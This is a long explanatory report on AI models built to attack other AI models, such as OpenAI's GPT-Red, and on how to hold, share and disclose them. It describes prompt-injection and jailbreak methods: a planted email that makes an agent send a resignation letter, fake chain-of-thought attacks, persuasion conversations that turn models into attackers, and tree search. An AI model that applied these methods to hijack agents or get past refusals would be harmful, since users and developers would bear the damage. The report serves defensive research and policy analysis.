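# Custody, access and disclosure for AI models built to attack other AI models

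## What attack models are and why developers build them

An attack model is an AI model trained or set up to produce inputs that make other AI models fail. The model it attacks is called the target model. Both are usually large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and increasingly behind agents that browse the web, read email and run code on a person's behalf. Developers build attack models for red-teaming, which means attacking a system in its owner's interest to find weaknesses before others do. The failures they look for are mostly jailbreaks and prompt injections, and understanding either requires knowing about the training it defeats.

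### Refusals, rankings and two ways around them

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned to write. They show it good answers to such requests, or they send it the requests and reward it for declining. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company trains Claude to turn down questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, but that models remain vulnerable to attack.

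A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse to write a scam email, but write one when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a swindler reads his latest email aloud. Real jailbreaks are more elaborate, but they also present a request for the same harmful content in a different form.

Deciding whose instructions a model should follow is a separate problem. A model reads the developer's set-up text, the user's request, and the contents of any web page or file it opens as one stream. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The remedy was to train the model to rank instructions by their source. If a developer has set up a car-salesman bot and the user asks for Spanish, the model should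 follow both instructions because they are compatible. If instructions conflict, the model is trained to answer as it would have without seeing the lower-ranking text.

OpenAI now ranks instructions by source, from highest to lowest authority: system, developer, user and tool, where "tool" covers web pages, files and other fetched material. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the ranking with a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, and when a pupil begs for just the answer, a properly trained model starts on the factoring instead. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models learn some of this behaviour without deliberate teaching, because ordinary training data is full of conversations in which the assistant obeys the system text.

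The ranking is a learned tendency, and it can fail. A prompt injection is text placed in a web page, email, file or message that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company's attack model found against Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. An attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats its contents as an instruction, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

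An injection is indirect when a third party supplies the text, and direct when the user types it to override the developer's instructions. Direct injections can look a lot like jailbreaks, but a jailbreak gets past trained refusals and need not contradict any earlier instruction, while an injection gets the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction over a higher-ranked one. The user is normally the person behind a jailbreak but is the victim of an indirect injection.

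### Why human testers are not enough

People have long attacked AI models by hand, and they still do. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest, with $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). But people work slowly and can try only a limited number of attacks.

The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), reports figures from Anthropic. In a bug bounty for a biosecurity classifier (a filter that screens for dangerous biology), testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more. In a separate test, human experts needed about 102,200 requests to find the first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while Anvil, an automated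 attack system that Anthropic built on Claude, needed 435. The experts presumably used scripts to send that many requests, so the comparison may be between two degrees of automation.

Developers need many attacks because they want to train on them as well as count them. Human exercises yield valuable examples, but OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) says they cannot supply the quantity and variety that training needs. A model trained on a small set overfits, learning to resist those attacks while staying vulnerable to attackers who adapt. *GPT-Red* also acknowledges that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that its attack model would miss. The argument therefore supports adding automated attacks to human testing, which none of these developers proposes to stop.

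### Four kinds of attack model and their parts

Any attack model has several parts that someone could hold, copy or steal separately. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without going through its owner. The prompts are the written instructions given to the model. The harness is the software that lets the model query a target, read the result and try again. The attack archive stores attacks that have worked.

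The harness's effect on an attacker's success is easy to underrate. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested one fixed attacker with the same number of queries under two conditions, either making independent attempts or receiving each result before writing the next attack. The attacker succeeded more often when it received the results, and the advantage was greatest when it had many queries.

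"Attack success rate" there means the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack works. Other studies use the term for the share of individual attempts that work, and the two figures can differ widely. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the rate per attempt is 1%, but with 100 attempts per scenario, the rate per scenario is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The simplest kind of attack model is a general model instructed to attack. Many commercial models refuse such work, so for *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), an experienced red-teamer at the data company Scale AI wrote a conversation that persuaded a model to do it. The red-teamer wrote it with one of Anthropic's models, and it worked unedited on models from OpenAI and Google. Once persuaded, the attacker plans an attack and talks to the target. A separate judge model decides whether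 the attack succeeded, because attackers that graded themselves reported too many successes. The attacker then tries again with a record of its past failures. Strategies from human red-teamers helped most against the better-defended targets. A developer can avoid the need for persuasion by using an in-house "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual refusal training, as OpenAI did in the harness experiment.

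Developers can also fine-tune a small model, meaning train it further, to attack other models. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA did this with Qwen3-8B, an openly available model. A larger model first turned each attack goal into specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a marking scheme. The small model then wrote attacks, a target model answered them, and a judge scored the answers. The team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward. Garbled output earned the least, a well-formed attack that failed earned slightly more, and a successful attack earned much more. The trained model outperformed the original Qwen3-8B, even on goals that the team had kept out of training. With about eight billion parameters at the usual two bytes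 each, such a model takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

A search program's skill lies in its procedure, which generates candidate attacks, tries them, scores the answers, drops the weak attacks, varies the strong ones and repeats. Some programs vary attacks using evolutionary methods. Others have a language model rewrite them, building a tree of variants and pruning it. Another family uses the target's weights to calculate which changes to the text will help. That often requires inside access or many queries, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note that the resulting attacks carry over poorly to new models.

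Commercial tools now package many attack methods together. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that draws on more than 45 attack methods and 450 "transforms", which are ways of rewording or re-encoding a request. An operator states a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses the methods and runs them. The paper reports that this cuts weeks of work to hours, though that is the vendor's estimate of its own product.

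The strongest attack models are large models trained against live defenders. An early version, OpenAI's attacker for Atlas, could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the target agent and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revised the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker had an advantage over anyone else's. The later step was self-play, in which attacker and defenders train at the same time and each side faces a harder problem as the other improves. The best-documented example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5.

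| Kind | Weights | Prompts | Harness | Attack archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | Nothing special; any customer can rent the model | The valuable part, and only some pages of text | A simple loop with a judge model | Past conversations, reusable as examples |
| Small fine-tuned model | The valuable part, small enough to carry away | Goals and disguise methods | A target, a judge and marking schemes | Attacks that worked in training or testing |
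| Search program | Often none of its own | Templates and transforms | The valuable part | Grows with every job |
| Large model trained against defenders | The valuable part, and very expensive to make | Goals and scenario descriptions | A query tool and simulated targets | Large; the owner can replay it against other models |

Both trained kinds also have a training set-up, made up of the scenarios, the scoring rules and the code. Anyone with that set-up, a suitable starting model and enough computing power can make similar weights.

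### Two neighbours

A model with its refusals removed answers harmful questions itself, while an attack model gets another model to answer them. Refusal-free models are publicly available. For example, Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, worked with a public copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been removed. The two categories overlap because a model that never refuses won't refuse to attack other models, and Kritz and colleagues say that earlier researchers commonly used one for that reason. But Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately started with a safety-trained model and still got an effective attacker, so removing refusals isn't required.

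Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also limit how useful an attack model is to a criminal. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested a range of models on 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. Someone satisfied with the open model's answers often doesn't need a jailbreak. A jailbreak is useful when the closed model is considerably more capable, or when the attacker wants to hijack someone else's system, since having their own compliant model doesn't help with that.

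A cyber-capable model finds and exploits flaws in ordinary software. It produces exploits (code or techniques that use a software flaw), sometimes for zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. An attack model targets AI models. The distinction is less clear in two cases. A jailbreak can unlock a cyber-capable model, and Anthropic has opened a programme through which researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. A prompt injection against a coding agent can also lead to stolen passwords or deleted files, which looks to the victim much like any other break-in.

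Evidence about cyber-capable models is often the closest available guide to attack models, because there have been more public incidents involving them. Public knowledge of attack models comes largely from their makers' own test results. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The comparison is imperfect because a software owner can usually patch a particular flaw, while retraining a model only lowers the rate at which attacks succeed. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

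### Useful to whoever holds it

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues set three aims for their attacker, each of which would suit a criminal as well as it suits OpenAI. It should work as a drop-in red-teamer against any target, including models that don't exist yet. Its attacks should be varied, and they should be valid, meaning that a real adversary, who might control only one web page or email, could carry them out.

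Building a weaker attack model would reduce the risk of misuse, but it would also make the defender trained against it less robust. In the same team's experiments, defenders that trained against a self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up more robust than those that faced a fixed, prompted one. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, to keep its attack skills from hostile users while still using it to make the deployed models more robust. This protects OpenAI's own models best, since those are the ones it can retrain. Other companies' models get no such benefit from attacks they are never exposed to.

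Separation leaves three decisions to make. Custody covers who holds the attack model, its harness and its attack archive, and how the holder stores, logs and retires them. Access covers who may use the model and at what access tier, from holding the weights down to reading a summary of findings. Disclosure covers what to publish, whom to tell and when. It includes coordinated disclosure, which means telling the owner of a flawed system first and publishing after an agreed time.

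An organisation can be strict about one of these decisions and generous about another. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house but has published its training method and a selection of its attacks. An organisation can also make different choices for different parts of an attack model. Dreadnode, for example, builds its agent on an open-source toolkit. For a prompted attack model, the decisions are almost a single decision, because anyone with the full prompts and an ordinary customer account has the attack model. Kritz and colleagues described their method publicly but printed only excerpts of the conversation behind it.

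## How strong attack models are and how hard they are to reproduce

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on 15 July 2026, finds prompt injections that human testers and the general model it was built from both miss. Cheaper attackers, built from models that anyone can download or rent, still sometimes break well-defended targets. OpenAI's benefit from keeping GPT-Red to itself depends on how much the model outperforms these cheaper attackers.

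### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues made most of their training scenarios out of tasks that OpenAI already used to train its products, such as searching the web, handling email and writing code. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The training software picks a scenario, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender model. It also picks a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result or the body of one email, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address.
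2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It reads what the defender did, revises the draft and tries again until it is satisfied or runs out of time. Only the final version counts.
3. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the scenario's rules, for example by having the wrong format or running too long. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The software inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
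5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models.

If the defender earned its reward only for resisting attacks, it could win every round by refusing to do anything. The checks in step 3 stop the attacker from taking a similar shortcut. Without them, it might learn to tamper with things that no real criminal could reach.

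OpenAI started GPT-Red's training from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. It mixed ordinary tasks into the training so that GPT-Red stayed good at coding and following instructions. The run took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues give no figure in chips or dollars, but they call the run the largest published safety training run.

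The team used many defenders because training against a single one produced a worse attacker. In early trials with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow style of attack. With several defenders, each robust to different attacks, no single trick worked on all of them, so the attacker had to learn to probe each one for its own weaknesses. To check this, the team trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks that had worked on one against the other eight. These attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had been tailoring them. When the team trained an attacker against a defender that was left unchanged, the attacker got good at beating that defender but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

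During training, GPT-Red had more information about its targets than most outsiders would have. It sometimes saw everything the defender did after reading the attack, and it often saw the probability the defender assigned to each word. It could also write programs to test many variants of an attack at once.

### What GPT-Red achieved in tests

GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios in-house from a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection, removed the attacks that people had written, and had GPT-Red write new ones. Both GPT-Red and the human red-teamers targeted GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

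By July 2026, GPT-5.1 was easy to attack. OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by source, but had not yet begun training its models against self-play attackers. The rebuilt contest also left out the safeguards a finished product puts around a model, so attacks look more successful than they would be in practice.

The team ran GPT-5.5 through the same scenarios, which helps separate the effect of the harness from the effect of GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without querying the target. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. So part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from testing and revising, which anyone with a capable model can reproduce with a simple loop.

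A second test compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 more directly. Each had to get a coding agent, running on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, to leak data in ten tasks. Both used the same harness, which let them choose the order of the tasks and apply lessons from one to the next, and the team ran each attacker three times. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. GPT-Red also used fewer tokens (the chunks of text used to measure a model's work) for what it achieved. Ten tasks is a small sample, but this is the clearest published evidence of what GPT-Red's training added. Nearly all the published tests are against OpenAI's own models. The exception is a test on a vending-machine agent in the company's office.

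GPT-Red's best-known discovery is the "fake chain-of-thought" attack. Many models write out working notes, called a chain of thought, before they act. An early version of GPT-Red learned to plant text that imitates those notes, so the target mistakes the planted conclusions for its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* quotes GPT-Red researcher Chris Choquette-Choo comparing the attack to telling a model that 1+1=3 and that it has already verified this. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

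The attack was new to OpenAI's team, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an outside group, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, discovered it independently at about the same time, so keeping GPT-Red in-house could not have kept the attack secret.

### Falling success against GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Published success rates for attacks on the trained model range from 0.05% to 23% because they come from different tests.

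| Figure | Attacks | Target | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | GPT-Red's indirect injections in the rebuilt contest | GPT-5.1 | Share of scenarios with a successful attack |
| Under 4% | GPT-Red's indirect injections in the rebuilt contest | GPT-5.6 | Average success across attempts |
| 0.05% | GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average success across attempts |
| Under 10% | Fake chain-of-thought attacks, used as direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | Share of attacks that worked |
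| Under 23% | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, as reported by The Next Web | GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that worked |

The 84% and the "under 4%" both come from the contest scenarios, but they are not a before-and-after comparison, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would break about 56% of scenarios. Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios may be close to unbreakable, so the true figure is probably lower than 56%, but it would still be well above 4%.

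The 0.05% figure, or one attempt in 2,000, applies only to direct injections, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a hostile web page. The 23% figure covers only the strongest attacks, which had worked more than 90% of the time on an older GPT-5 model.

In the paper's toughest test, which gets less attention, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept some groups of scenarios, and the whole field of agentic coding, out of its training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Some of the remaining failures are scoring errors, but clearly not all. GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that people had written for the contest.

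In all of these tests, the attacker was not updated while the defender improved. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then learned from GPT-Red's attacks. A successor to GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 would presumably find new weaknesses, so OpenAI plans to keep building stronger attackers.

### Where GPT-Red is weak

GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and on jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues say its success rates were "non-trivial" in every setting it trained on, but the main results all concern prompt injection. In one image exercise it produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt containing a malicious link. In its jailbreak exercises it steered conversations towards forbidden help and received more reward the closer the target came to a fully harmful answer. The Next Web reports that human testers keep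 catching things it misses.

GPT-Red's proven strengths would help a criminal hijack someone's email agent. Getting a model to help with a chemical weapon requires a jailbreak, quite possibly over several turns, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how good GPT-Red is at jailbreaking.

### Cheaper ways to get an attacker

Choquette-Choo has said that training a "super-attacker" from OpenAI's idea is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do", The Next Web reports. This is clearly true of GPT-Red. OpenAI had the weights of a frontier model, a computing budget on the scale of a product launch, a large stock of realistic agent tasks and strong defenders to train it against. Few organisations have all four. Anthropic may, since it has built Anvil, but no published test compares Anvil with GPT-Red.

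For someone who only wants to break a model, the cheapest option is to rent an existing model and persuade it to act as the attacker. In 2025, Kritz and colleagues showed that the same persuasive conversation turned ten of the twelve commercial and open models they tried into attackers, without any training. The two exceptions were an early version of Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, which kept going back to refusing, and DeepSeek-R1, which misinterpreted its role as doing the harmful thing itself.

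They tested the resulting attackers on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Sonnet 3.7 got OpenAI's GPT-4o to comply with 97.5% of them, about as many as expert human red-teamers managed. Sonnet 3.5 was harder to attack. The best of these attackers against it, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and some older methods did better. A request counted as a success if at least one attack worked, and an attacker could have up to ten tries with each of nine strategies. None succeeded on its first try. In a separate test on 50 requests, the team had each model attack a copy of itself. Over 12 months of releases, success rates in that test rose by 28% for Anthropic's models and by 66% for both Google's and OpenAI's, because the models' ability to attack improved faster than their ability to resist.

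Those targets are now outdated, and a company that rents out an attack model can watch for criminal use and close the account. A criminal can avoid this by running a model on their own hardware.

After a small amount of training, 85% of attacks by NVIDIA's April 2026 attack model worked on the kinds of goal it had practised, up from 33.89% for the original Qwen3-8B. On goals it had never seen, the success rate rose only from 20.87% to 29.35%, although another version reached 37.8%. Padmakumar and colleagues used 16 H100 chips for about 15 hours per pass through the training data, and their best results on practised goals took three passes, or roughly 720 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost a little over $2,000.

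However, the targets were small open models, so these figures don't show that the attacker would work against a frontier system. Its success on some of the new goals also peaked before training ended, probably because it was overfitting to the goals it trained on. Each version trained against one target, the same setup that gave OpenAI's team narrow attackers. On a small budget, it seems much easier to train a model to carry out familiar attacks than to handle new ones.

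*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on current frontier models. Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using 7,826 harmful requests. He used an open-source harness and open-weight Qwen models that had their refusals removed and were small enough to run on local machines. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

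The most effective method was tree search, in which the attacker keeps developing the more promising versions of a request. It worked on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback from the target, worked on 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6% respectively. Fixed disguises such as ciphers succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts against the two models they were tested on. Franco counted a total of 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. These totals aren't directly comparable, because Fable 5.1 was tested with only two of the four methods and one campaign against Fable 5 stopped partway.

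The attacks also succeeded quickly. Just over half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first of its three steps. An attacker at this level gains little from more time or a bigger budget.

Franco's comparisons between models need some care. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the requests in the tree-search and persuasion tests, which lowers its failure rate. Among the requests each model answered, tree search broke Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 about equally often, at 10.1% and 9.7%. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker than the other two, so it may look weaker partly because the attacker was stronger. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring around a finished product. Results varied widely by type of harm, with tree search working on 10.2% of child-safety requests to Fable 5 but only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests.

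A free attack model that succeeds on one request in 20 is enough for someone who wants any embarrassing output, but it works poorly for someone who needs a particular answer.

Franco's study and Kritz's both concern jailbreaks, where GPT-Red's strength is least clear. For attacks that hijack agents, the best evidence on cheap attackers is OpenAI's own comparison, in which GPT-5.5 with a query loop already beat the human contestants. GPT-5.5 might well refuse to help an outsider do this, but Kritz and colleagues overcame such refusals in most 2025 models.

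### How the capability gap affects success

Success against a given target also depends on how capable the attacker is, and open models keep getting more capable. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The researchers first fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples each to remove their refusals. Each attacker then tried to get the targets to comply with 50 harmful requests, using up to four published methods and up to 25 attempts per request. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

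Capability here means the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success across targets rose almost linearly with its own score. Against a single target, success followed an S-shaped curve, staying high while the attacker was more capable than the target and falling quickly once the target was more capable.

To describe that curve, the team converted scores and success rates with the logit function, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches out the ends of the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale the relationship becomes a straight line:

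logit(success rate) = *a* + *b* × (capability gap)

The gap is the attacker's converted score minus the target's, *a* reflects how vulnerable the target is to an attacker of equal capability, and *b* is how steeply success changes with the gap. With invented values of *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, an evenly matched attacker succeeds on 50% of requests. An attacker one unit ahead, roughly the distance between exam scores of 50% and 73%, succeeds on 88%. An attacker one unit behind succeeds on 12%, and one two units behind succeeds on 2%.

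A model already in use has a fixed score, while the attackers that anyone can download keep improving, so a model its developer leaves alone becomes easier to break. This happened within months in Franco's study. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, the attacker from the first round was no longer the strongest available, and Franco replaced it with a newer and slightly smaller one. More capable targets are harder for a given attacker to break, so Panfilov and colleagues expect human red-teamers to become less effective as new models improve.

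But the curve is only a tendency, and a developer's models can resist attacks better or worse than it predicts. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. Fable 5.1 gave way to simple persuasion far more often than its predecessor did, and a change of attacker doesn't easily explain so large a difference. The study's attackers were also general models following published attack methods, with no training in attacking.

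### What custody can protect

GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 began with the same weights, so the difference between them comes from the training that followed rather than from general capability. GPT-Red's advantage showed up on the harder data-theft tasks, where GPT-5.5 stalled. Custody of GPT-Red's weights protects that advantage. A thief would get an attacker that works on well-defended systems and in unfamiliar situations, and so far nobody has shown a cheap way to build one.

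Custody does much less to stop attacks below that level. The method is public, anyone can use tree search, and a rented or downloaded model will already break an easy target. Most criminals can choose their victims, and they will pick badly defended agents. Locking up GPT-Red helps the owners of hardened systems, who would otherwise face an attacker their defences have never been exposed to, but it doesn't help the owners of those badly defended agents.

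The advantage will also shrink. Once an open-weight model is as capable as GPT-5.5, anyone will be able to start where OpenAI started, and the remaining obstacles will be computing power, realistic scenarios and good defenders to train against. Other large developers already have the computing power and scenarios because they train their own agents. The defenders may be hardest for an outsider to replace. An outsider can train an attack model against open models, but the attacks it learns may not work on closed ones, and training against a closed model through a customer account means sending its owner an enormous number of attacks.

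OpenAI needs to guard the training set-up at least as carefully as the weights. Any one version of GPT-Red depends on the capability of GPT-5.5, but someone who stole only the scenarios, the code and the defenders could use them to train next year's best open model and get a stronger attacker than the one OpenAI is protecting.

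## What a leak would give away and how long it would stay useful

A thief might get only part of an attack model at first. Someone could copy the attack archive from a shared drive, or use a colleague's login for a weekend, without obtaining the weights. The part that leaked determines what the thief can do next and whether the owner can undo the loss.

### What each part is worth to a thief

| Part | What a thief can do with it | Could the owner notice? | Can the owner reverse the loss? |
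|---|---|---|---|
| Attack archive | Replay attacks that have worked, or use them to train a new attacker | Only if access logs record the copying | No, but the owner knows which attacks to fix |
| Harness and prompts | Turn another capable model into an attacker | Probably not, since the files are small | No, though public tools do much the same job |
| Temporary query access | Generate new attacks until the owner closes the account | Yes, if somebody checks the request logs | The access, yes; the attacks already taken, no |
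| Weights | Generate new attacks indefinitely and train the model further | While the thief is copying them, but not afterwards | No |

The archive is the easiest part to use, but it may contain fewer useful attacks than its size suggests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest that OpenAI later rebuilt to test GPT-Red. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. When the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, many failed on the same model they had beaten. Some were also near-copies of each other. One contestant contributed 63 attacks based on a single template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Training a model to resist that template could make all 63 attacks useless against it.

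The harness and prompts are probably worth the least. Their most valuable component may be the judge that decides which attacks worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that a judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly passes a share *f* of failed attacks, the chance of at least one false success in *K* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*. If one attack in 2,000 works and the judge wrongly passes 1% of failures, the thief would have to sort through about 20 false successes for every real one.

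A thief with temporary query access can build a small archive of attacks. If they generate 10,000 before the owner closes the account, they keep about five that work on the intended target at a 0.05% success rate, or 9,500 at a 95% success rate.

The weights are the most valuable thing to steal because a thief can keep training them. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a trained starting point helps. The researchers trained an open model of four billion parameters to attack two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra. At first every attack failed, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reward and the attacker learned nothing. The researchers solved this by training it on a series of increasingly robust targets. The final attacker broke Terra in 45.0% of test scenarios within ten attempts.

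The team then trained that attacker against a new target, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and the share of scenarios in which it succeeded within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. It also broke the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, in 73.9% of scenarios, even though Meta had reported that this version resisted prompt injection better. A thief with GPT-Red's weights could likewise skip the early stage of training in which no attacks succeed. A stolen archive might also help by giving a new attacker some early successes to learn from.

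Yin and colleagues beat recent frontier models with a small attacker, using only ordinary customer access to the closed models, and they released their code. GPT-Red therefore looks less exceptional, and custody of it protects less than OpenAI's comparisons suggest, at least for indirect prompt injection. How much less is unclear because nobody has published a test of both attackers on the same targets.

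### A simple model of a stolen archive and a stolen generator

Suppose a thief takes an archive of *N* working attacks, and half of the remaining attacks stop working every *h* months. After *t* months, the number still working is:

*N* · 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If 1,000 attacks leak and their half-life is six months, 250 still work after a year and about 16 after three years. If the half-life is three months, only about 62 still work after a year.

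A thief who steals a generator, meaning the weights and a harness to run them, can keep producing new attacks. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of working, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red and its precursor give two extremes. Direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 0.05% of the time, so a success takes about 2,000 attempts. Fake chain-of-thought attacks against GPT-5.1 worked at least 95% of the time, so a success takes about one attempt.

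Luck matters a lot when *p* is small. At *p* = 0.0005, a thief who makes 2,000 attempts has a 37% chance of no success. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 6,000 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. In Yin and colleagues' tests against Terra, 18.3% of individual attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, ten per scenario would break 87% of scenarios, but they actually broke 45.0%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models this variation by giving each prompt its own success rate, drawn from a log-normal distribution, where most values are small and a few are much larger.

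The 2,000 figure could therefore be badly wrong for any particular target. Suppose half of all scenarios have a 0.1% success rate and the other half are unbreakable. The average is still 0.05%, but a thief would need about 1,000 attempts for a scenario in the first half and would never succeed in the second.

Repeating an attack helps only if the attack or the target's response changes between attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment where neither changed, so a long series of attempts was no more useful than a single attempt.

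Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent 60 harmful prompts to three small open models, up to ten times each, to test whether *p*, the chance of success per attempt, stays constant when an attacker repeats the same prompt. On two models *p* stayed roughly flat, but only ten prompts worked on those two models combined. On the third, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, *p* fell: 43% of prompts had worked by the fifth attempt, and only another 9% had by the tenth. The easiest prompts succeed first and drop out, so the average would fall even if each prompt's chance stayed the same.

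An attacker that learns from each failure, as GPT-Red does, can do better than the formula predicts. The value of *p* also changes over time, falling when a developer hardens the target and rising when a thief trains the generator further.

### How quickly stored attacks stop working

If nobody changes a model or its safeguards, attacks on it keep working. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks over more than four months on 189 hosted model endpoints (the addresses through which customers use a model). The checks found likely changes at only 29. They relied on the probabilities a model assigns to words, so they would miss a new filter placed in front of the model.

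When a developer does replace a model, some attacks fail even if nobody has trained the new model to resist them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) measured how many. For each of 25 sets of training data, the team took three models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its data. The team then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, again varying only the seed, which made 150 models. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on every model, 20 times each.

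A prompt counted as reliable if the model failed to refuse it at least 90% of the time. When two models shared a pretraining run, 75.0% of the prompts that were reliable on one were also reliable on the other. The figure was 60.9% for models from different runs on the same data, barely more than the 58.7% for models trained on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that didn't.

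This is less reassuring for defenders than the paper's title suggests. The most effective 10% of prompts against one model worked only about 7% less often against a model trained separately on the same data. A thief with a large archive could try many attacks, so a change in which one worked best would hardly matter.

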